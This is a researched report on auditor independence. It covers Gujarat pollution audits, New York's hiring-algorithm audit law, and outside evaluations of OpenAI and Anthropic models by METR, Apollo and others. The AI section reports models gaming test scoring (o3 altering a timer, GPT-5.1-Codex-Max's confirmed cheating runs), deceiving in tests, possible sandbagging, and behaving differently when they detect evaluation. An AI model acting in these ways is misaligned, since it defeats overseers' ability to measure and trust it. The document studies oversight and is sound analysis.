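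1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
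4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

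Under the old rules, many of the auditors' readings were false. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was about 29 percentage points higher for auditors than for the colleges.

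In the treatment group, this gap fell by about 80%, to roughly five percentage points. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules, so the change can't be due to better auditors choosing to join the treatment group. This matters for the hiring dispute because it suggests that an auditor's honesty depends partly on the terms of the job, not only on whether the auditor is an academic or a consultant.

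Duflo and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives removed most but not all of the false reporting.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine and kept them.

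The experiment does not show that a central pool of money alone would be enough. Every treated factory got the random assignment, the central payment, the higher fee and the checks together, so the researchers could not measure the effect of each. They thought the parts depended on one another. Without checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the factory.

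The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend in the other group. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Hiring audits differ from the Gujarat audits in important ways. Nobody has shown that ORCAA or Wilson's team invented a result. The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. A second team can also measure a chimney's emissions again at fairly low cost, but it would need the applicants' data to check an impact ratio.

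Like the auditors in the Gujarat reform, the pymetrics auditors received a fixed fee that did not depend on their findings. But pymetrics had chosen them, and the contract did not provide for a second team to repeat their measurements. Wilson's team had to delete the data when the project ended, so a second team would have had to ask pymetrics for it.

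## New York City's required audits, still paid for by the audited side

HireVue and pymetrics chose to have their algorithms audited in 2020, but New York City has required audits of some hiring algorithms since July 5, 2023, when it began enforcing the first law of its kind. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

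The law limits the client's control over two decisions by setting a minimum scope for the audit and requiring publication. The employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which DCWP defines narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that weights an algorithm's score at 30%, a résumé review at 35% and an interview at 35% would normally be exempt, even though a low score could easily keep someone from getting the job. An employer that used the same product but weighted the score at 40% and the other two at 30% each would need an audit.

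The law also covers a tool only if a computer helped choose its inputs or their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, point out that this exempts a formula with weights set by hand, even if someone chose the weights in order to discriminate. (Other laws would still forbid that.) They blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

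Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. They don't have to tell the city that they use a tool, or explain why they think it is exempt.

### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Including the combinations improves on the 2020 pymetrics audit, whose auditors had agreed to leave them out. The employer must publish these figures, along with the size of each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The auditor may skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

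If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares how often members of each group score above the median. This works for any such tool, but few employers set their pass mark at the median. If two equal-sized groups have bell-shaped scores with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the ratio of the lower-scoring group's pass rate to the other's is about 0.85 at the median but can fall below 0.7 at a strict pass mark. The published audit would not show this larger gap.

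Auditors must normally use data from real candidates, but they can pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data, however little, or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

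The law sets no passing score for an audit. DCWP's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, the employer could post those numbers and keep using the tool. The city confirms in its guidance that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit, though it reminds employers that they must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

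### Who counts as independent

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and exclude anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify.

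Employers must make sure an audit takes place, but a vendor may arrange one for its own product. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, so whoever arranges the audit can choose the auditor, and normally pays. The rules don't limit how long an auditor may serve the same client or require anyone to disclose the fee. They also allow the auditor to take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

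New York has neither the random assignment of auditors used in the Gujarat experiment nor the certification and term limits that Gujarat had before the experiment.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They found wide disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor, and auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. In nine interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients, even though the city had set no standard. The interviews are better evidence of what problems auditors face than of how common those problems are, because the researchers sent 42 invitations and some auditors with published audits declined.

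### Harver's 2025 audit

In July 2025 the auditing firm BABL AI completed an audit of the game-based assessments that Harver acquired with pymetrics. Harver had run the bias tests itself the month before, on applicants from 2024, and BABL AI gave an opinion on Harver's account of those tests. BABL AI's staff inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched selected parts of the analysis. They don't describe reading the source code, as the Northeastern University team did in 2020, or rerunning the whole analysis.

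BABL AI concluded that the testing and results followed its criteria "in all material respects", and gave a "pass" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. It acknowledges that no generally accepted standards exist for auditing algorithms. It wrote criteria to fit the New York law and borrowed its other standards mostly from financial auditing, including a US standard on audit evidence, an international standard for assurance reports, and the independence rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. Its general method comes from *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024). BABL AI says its fee did not depend on its decision, but it does not say how large the fee was.

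A vendor with a ratio below 0.8 can still pass under these criteria if it gives a justification for the result. BABL AI states that it did not certify the product as "bias-free", although Harver claims more than this in its introduction. BABL AI also did not decide whether the law covers the product, and audited it as though the law did.

Harver's ratios were good. The lowest for any group large enough to count was 0.914, for Asian applicants. Readers can check the division and confirm that the tables by gender and by race each add up to 474,711 applicants, including those whose gender or race is unknown.

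The main weakness in these figures is that Harver did not know the race of 317,513 applicants, or 67% of the total. The published tables allow a rough check on whether this matters. They imply that about 53.2% of applicants who gave their gender but not their race passed, compared with 55.4% of those who gave both.

This difference is probably too small to hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose the applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix as the others, and the pass rate for Black applicants, the highest of any group, stayed at 59%. The Hispanic ratio would then be below 0.8 only if no more than about 44% of the Hispanic applicants in the unknown group had passed, compared with 54% of those who gave their race. That seems unlikely, though nothing in the document rules it out.

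Harver tested only the default pass mark, the 50th percentile, although clients can change it and the product also has a "highly recommended" tier. It left out people who did not finish the games. The tables combine the results of different models and name no employer or job, so readers can't see low ratios in particular positions, which is where the 2026 study of pymetrics' applicants found them. Black applicants had the lowest ratio by race in BABL AI's 2023 audit and the highest pass rate in this audit. The cause could be new models, new clients or different applicants, but neither company explains the change.

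Even so, in large part because of the law, an applicant can learn much more from this document than from HireVue's 2020 audit report, which contained no impact ratios.

### What employers posted, and what they didn't

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

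The study can't show how many of the 391 employers were breaking the law, although it found no posted audit for about 95% of them. An employer without a posted audit might not use a hiring algorithm, might have decided that its algorithm was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad audit and hidden it. The 18 audits would mean 9% compliance if 200 of the employers used covered tools, and 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

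The same freedom makes the published results hard to interpret. In the audits the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring algorithms may be that even-handed, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the high ratios may be explained by employers' discretion. An employer that sees a bad result can give the score less weight, decide that it is now exempt, and publish nothing. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). If those tools were biased, applicants may have benefited, but the published audits would not show that.

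Some audits did report bad results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected 116 audits published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is about 56%. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, but few employers would have published them without a legal duty.

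The quality of the audits varied a lot. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the "applicants" had scores from a random number generator, so they couldn't be used to judge the tool. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to whichever group was being measured. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same demographic mix as the others.

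JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to share results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting, which HireVue hired in 2023, had done all of them. The law allows this, since employers can pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell how much of the evidence comes from JetBlue.

Gerchick and colleagues also found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a client on anything. The criteria may be easy to meet, clients may fix problems before the audit ends, or clients that fail may not publish.

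### Enforcement

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But DCWP relied on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the department had taken action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. DCWP had checked 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had not used its own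 enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A Comptroller newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP especially struggled to find violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city therefore could not reliably tell which employers were exempt either.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because they would let officials question an employer's claim to be exempt. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* told employers to expect stronger enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert about the department's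 work in general, did the same, citing more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Both firms advise employers, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the risk.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also calls for a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Illinois's law targets the discrimination itself, whereas New York's audit law targets the failure to get and publish an audit.

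Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want regulators to approve auditors and make them disclose financial relationships. That would tighten New York's definition of independence, though the client could still choose among the approved auditors. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. Audits would then be much easier to find, but the city would also need a register of the tools employers consider exempt to learn who is wrongly claiming an exemption.

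## How frontier AI developers used outside evaluators, 2023 to 2025

New York's law required employers to get an audit, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose to invite outside evaluators. OpenAI's terms are public in some detail. They gave it most of the powers over its evaluators that HireVue and pymetrics had over their auditors in 2020, and more power in one respect. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, so the test results for those models are now useful mainly as a record of how the arrangements worked.

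### The first invitations

In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team, which later became a separate nonprofit called METR, also tested Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI treated the work as part of its red teaming, in which outside experts try to get a model to do harmful things. OpenAI acknowledged that the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and did not have the final version, which was better at some tasks relevant to the tests.

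METR has since described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and research collaborations, and said that nobody should regard it as an audit. METR did all of the work under a nondisclosure agreement, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the models' release, and it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

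A METR staff member said the organization feared making companies look safer than they were, because people might assume that METR officially oversaw the AI companies and would speak up if it found anything alarming. The staff member acknowledged that METR could not promise every company a thorough evaluation at short notice, but thought that companies' reluctance to give access and share information was the bigger obstacle.

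OpenAI used more outside evaluators for its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It gave early access to METR, which tested how well the models could work on their own, and to Apollo Research, which tested for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models' skill at cyberattacks. The US AI Safety Institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute tested these along with chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. Both government institutes needed OpenAI's permission to test the models before release, even though they don't depend on its money.

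In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, xAI said it had not commissioned outside tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model it was asked about. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it had, but would not name the evaluators.

### Partnership and no company involvement

*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and labels each as a "partnership" or as having "no company involvement". Ten of the 13 entries from March 2023 through November 2025 are partnerships. Eight of those ten cover OpenAI models and four cover Anthropic models, with two covering both.

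The three evaluations without company involvement were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. These companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so METR could test the models without permission. It could not do this with an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model, and had to either accept the developer's terms or wait for the launch.

### Payment and credits

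METR says it does not accept compensation for its evaluations. It does accept access and free model use, in the form of tokens (the units of text by which developers charge), from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside evaluators, and some decline it. OpenAI doesn't name them or publish the amounts. In the survey, it said only that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". It says no payment depends on the results.

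OpenAI counts free credits as compensation, along with direct payment. By that definition METR is compensated, although METR evidently uses the word to mean only money. Free credits matter because testing a model on long tasks uses a lot of tokens, and an evaluator that had to buy them could do less research. Still, credits seem less likely to sway an evaluator than a fee that pays its staff, or than its need for permission to test the next model.

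### The right to approve publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt lets an evaluator use its work for research and academic publication if it submits the text for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's approval to those grounds.

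The definition of confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, which the pymetrics contract had excluded.

Evaluators may publish freely about the public version of a model. But the excerpts treat each unreleased snapshot as a non-public model, so findings about an early version could stay confidential after the finished model comes out. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, a long time in this field. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an individual evaluator may have better or worse terms.

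Developers have even more control over system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release. It also said that the longest continuous access it gave any evaluator to o3 was more than two weeks, under usage limits higher than those for customers.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

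METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, shows how these terms operated, because METR published a dated account. It worked under what it calls a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. The evaluation went as follows in November 2025:

- **November 4:** METR got access to an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before it was finished.
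- **November 5:** METR got a version with visible reasoning traces, the notes a model writes to itself while working. It sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained and used the model.
- **November 7:** METR got a newer checkpoint.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the checklist.
- **November 11:** OpenAI told METR to treat the November 7 checkpoint as final.
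- **November 12:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.
- **November 19:** METR published its report.

METR was looking for two dangers. One was a model that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the other was a model that could acquire computing resources and survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task, as timed on skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

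p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated h at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which implies a b of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 29% on eight-hour tasks.

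The estimate also depended on how METR treated cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible attempts to game the scoring, and METR's staff confirmed 14. They counted those 14 as failures, which lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes. If they had counted the cheating as success and also dropped seven faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, still too low to change METR's conclusion.

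METR then projected that, in the worst case, the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. It concluded that further development over the next six months posed low risk if the trend held.

This conclusion relied on what OpenAI had told METR. OpenAI assured METR, for example, that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that METR knew of any technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Some of its confidence in the 20-hour bound came from confidential information, so readers can't check that part of the argument.

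METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material, not approve conclusions about risk. It reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone, and no other changes it considered problematic. But METR pointed out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and said the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still called the pilot an excellent step forward. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol carried the same notice about OpenAI's approval (METR, 2026).

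### The passage in the system card

OpenAI's system card for the model summarizes METR's report in about a page and links to the full text. The summary is accurate on the main points. It gives the correct estimate and range for the time horizon, and it states that the conclusion holds only if there is no significant break in the trend. However, it omits some of the report's other qualifications.

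OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 2 weeks" and used the locked, or final, checkpoint, but did not mention the bug. METR collected its main results after the warning on November 12, only two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. Some of the supporting evidence, including three of the five attempts at each of two long projects, came from an early checkpoint.

OpenAI also wrote that METR did not think sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or sabotage had significantly affected the results. METR had said this was unlikely, but added that its evidence was weak and that it was less confident than it would like to be. It had examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. In the summary, OpenAI "confirmed" that METR was not missing key information, but left out that METR had not verified what OpenAI told it.

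METR listed several things it had not assessed, including whether the model was aligned, whether people could misuse it, and whether it could help make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's summary names the two dangers METR did consider but omits this list and the fact that OpenAI had to approve METR's report.

HireVue's press release similarly left out qualifications. OpenAI's omissions are less serious, because anyone could follow the link and read METR's report without signing anything. But someone who read only the system card would think METR was more certain, and had checked more for itself, than METR claimed.

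### Too little time for o3

The best-known complaint about testing time concerned OpenAI's o3. METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of the TechCrunch article, includes a later clarification that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was cutting testing time from one model to the next.

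According to OpenAI's system card, METR worked for 15 days and tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, not the final models. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, thought OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

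The system card omits METR's remark about the short time but includes unfavorable findings. METR had caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one exercise on making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in five of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer. The card also reports METR's view that testing a fully trained model supports only limited assurances about safety. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish unfavorable findings, at least when they weren't serious enough to stop a release.

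The testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows more clearly how a shortage of time can affect an evaluation. OpenAI had added compaction, which lets the model keep working after it has filled the amount of text it can handle at once. In OpenAI's own tests, this made the model much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, but Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. The model solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one.

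OpenAI explained that Irregular did not have time to experiment extensively with compaction and so had not made full use of it. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, but Irregular may well have underestimated the model. OpenAI published both results, and readers who saw only Irregular's would have been falsely reassured.

### The redactions in METR's GPT-5 report

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR had three weeks and more information about the model than before. It also used its checklist for the first time, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, to deceive researchers about its abilities in a strategically significant way, or to survive on its own.

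OpenAI reviewed this report too. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had redacted:

- additional details and specific wording from the checklist;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces;
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1.

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a finding. But METR's confidence rested partly on the checklist, and readers had to judge OpenAI's assurances from a summary of it. The context about the interim report might also have helped them judge whether METR's work could still influence the release, which was six days away.

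OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes a more basic criticism from METR. The dangers METR studied can arise inside the company, through internal use or theft of the model, so by the time METR got access, the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed. A longer test just before release would not solve this. METR wanted such assessments done before or during training, or with a margin left for further development.

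### Apollo's correction

A system card can also be harsher than the evaluator's considered view, as OpenAI's was for GPT-5. It reported Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of test runs, compared with 8% for o3. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, published later, puts the rates at about 2.5% and 5.1%. Apollo had adopted a stricter definition of deception in one coding task, where GPT-5's rate fell from 57% to 2.1%.

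Apollo also withdrew an inference it had made from results in the system card. GPT-5 was less likely to deceive in runs where it showed awareness of being tested, which Apollo had taken as some evidence that the model behaved better when it thought it was being watched. The pattern mostly disappeared when Apollo looked at each test environment separately, because the environments that made the model suspect a test tended to differ from those that led it to deceive. In one environment, the model was more likely to deceive when it showed awareness of being tested.

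Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere, because in 48% of runs the model reasoned about how it would be graded. But the correction changed the numbers in OpenAI's favor, so the developer's spin does not explain every difference between a system card and an evaluator's report. Some differences arise because evaluators finish their analysis after the launch.

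### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model, and a malicious user can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below "High", its threshold for serious concern, in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

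OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods instead of repeating the experiment. It argued that few organizations outside the big AI companies had the infrastructure to run it. That is a fair reason, but the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's results. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with its authors.

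OpenAI also set the scope. According to METR, recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. Some of the changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI added training data on laboratory procedures with deliberate errors, which made its simulated attacker more capable.

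METR had urgently asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and it considered this request only partly met. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the remaining test, ProtocolQA, which concerns faults in laboratory procedures, seemed especially important to the classification. OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

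OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication, and METR disclosed one material edit. The report's discussion of the criteria for High had originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which METR did. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Keeping drafts private is normal, and authors might share less with reviewers who could quote from them. But METR was reporting on how OpenAI had responded to advice, and the differences between the draft and the final paper are evidence of that response. The edit also affected METR's account of the one urgent request it thought OpenAI had not fully met, so readers can't see all the reasons for METR's dissatisfaction.

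In its November 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed" through their recommendations. This account is more favorable than METR's report, which leaves the question of criteria partly open. OpenAI is more exact in the gpt-oss model card, where it gives the number of recommendations it did not adopt and says it will summarize the urgent ones among them.

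### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of very hard mathematics problems used to compare models. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%.

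Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support that same day, in a new version of its paper, but did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. More than 60 had contributed, according to The Decoder, and many had assumed that only Epoch would have the problems.

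Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to them and their solutions, except that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which it would withhold the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else.

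Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract explains Epoch's silence toward the public better than its silence toward the contributors. Epoch said it could have told all the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had told only some of them and had not named the company.

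Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong objected that a company could still benefit by testing many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score, an advantage its competitors lacked. Nobody showed that OpenAI had done this, and Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score yet, because it was still developing the problem set needed for an independent check.

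In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, according to Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). OpenAI said it had tuned this version for speed, so the December result may still have been accurate. But customers drawn to o3 by that result got a model that scored less than half as high on Epoch's test.

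## Outside reviewers with access inside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the model had been trained. The evidence needed to check those assurances was in OpenAI's records and in what its employees knew, so more time with the model would not have helped. Since late 2025, METR and a few other evaluators have begun to gain access to this kind of evidence. They review developers' arguments about risk, see some of the confidential material behind those arguments, and in some cases work in the developer's offices.

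In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside reviewers need access inside AI companies. Like METR in its work on GPT-5, Apollo points out that some of the most severe risks may arise long before release. Many depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo hopes to conduct such reviews itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

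### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer sets out its evidence and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. It was a pilot report on sabotage, which here means harm a model causes by acting against its developer's intentions. METR received confidential evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

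Like ORCAA's audit of HireVue, METR's review consisted of reading and interviewing, but METR could also draw on tests of several Claude models that it had run earlier for other purposes. The existing documents were probably the best of the confidential evidence because staff had not written them with a reviewer in mind, though Anthropic still decided which ones to share.

In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review discussed the redactions, so readers had an account of them from someone who had seen the missing text. METR had no requested redactions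 to rule on for its next review, in May.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model would act against its developer's intentions. METR doubted the tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

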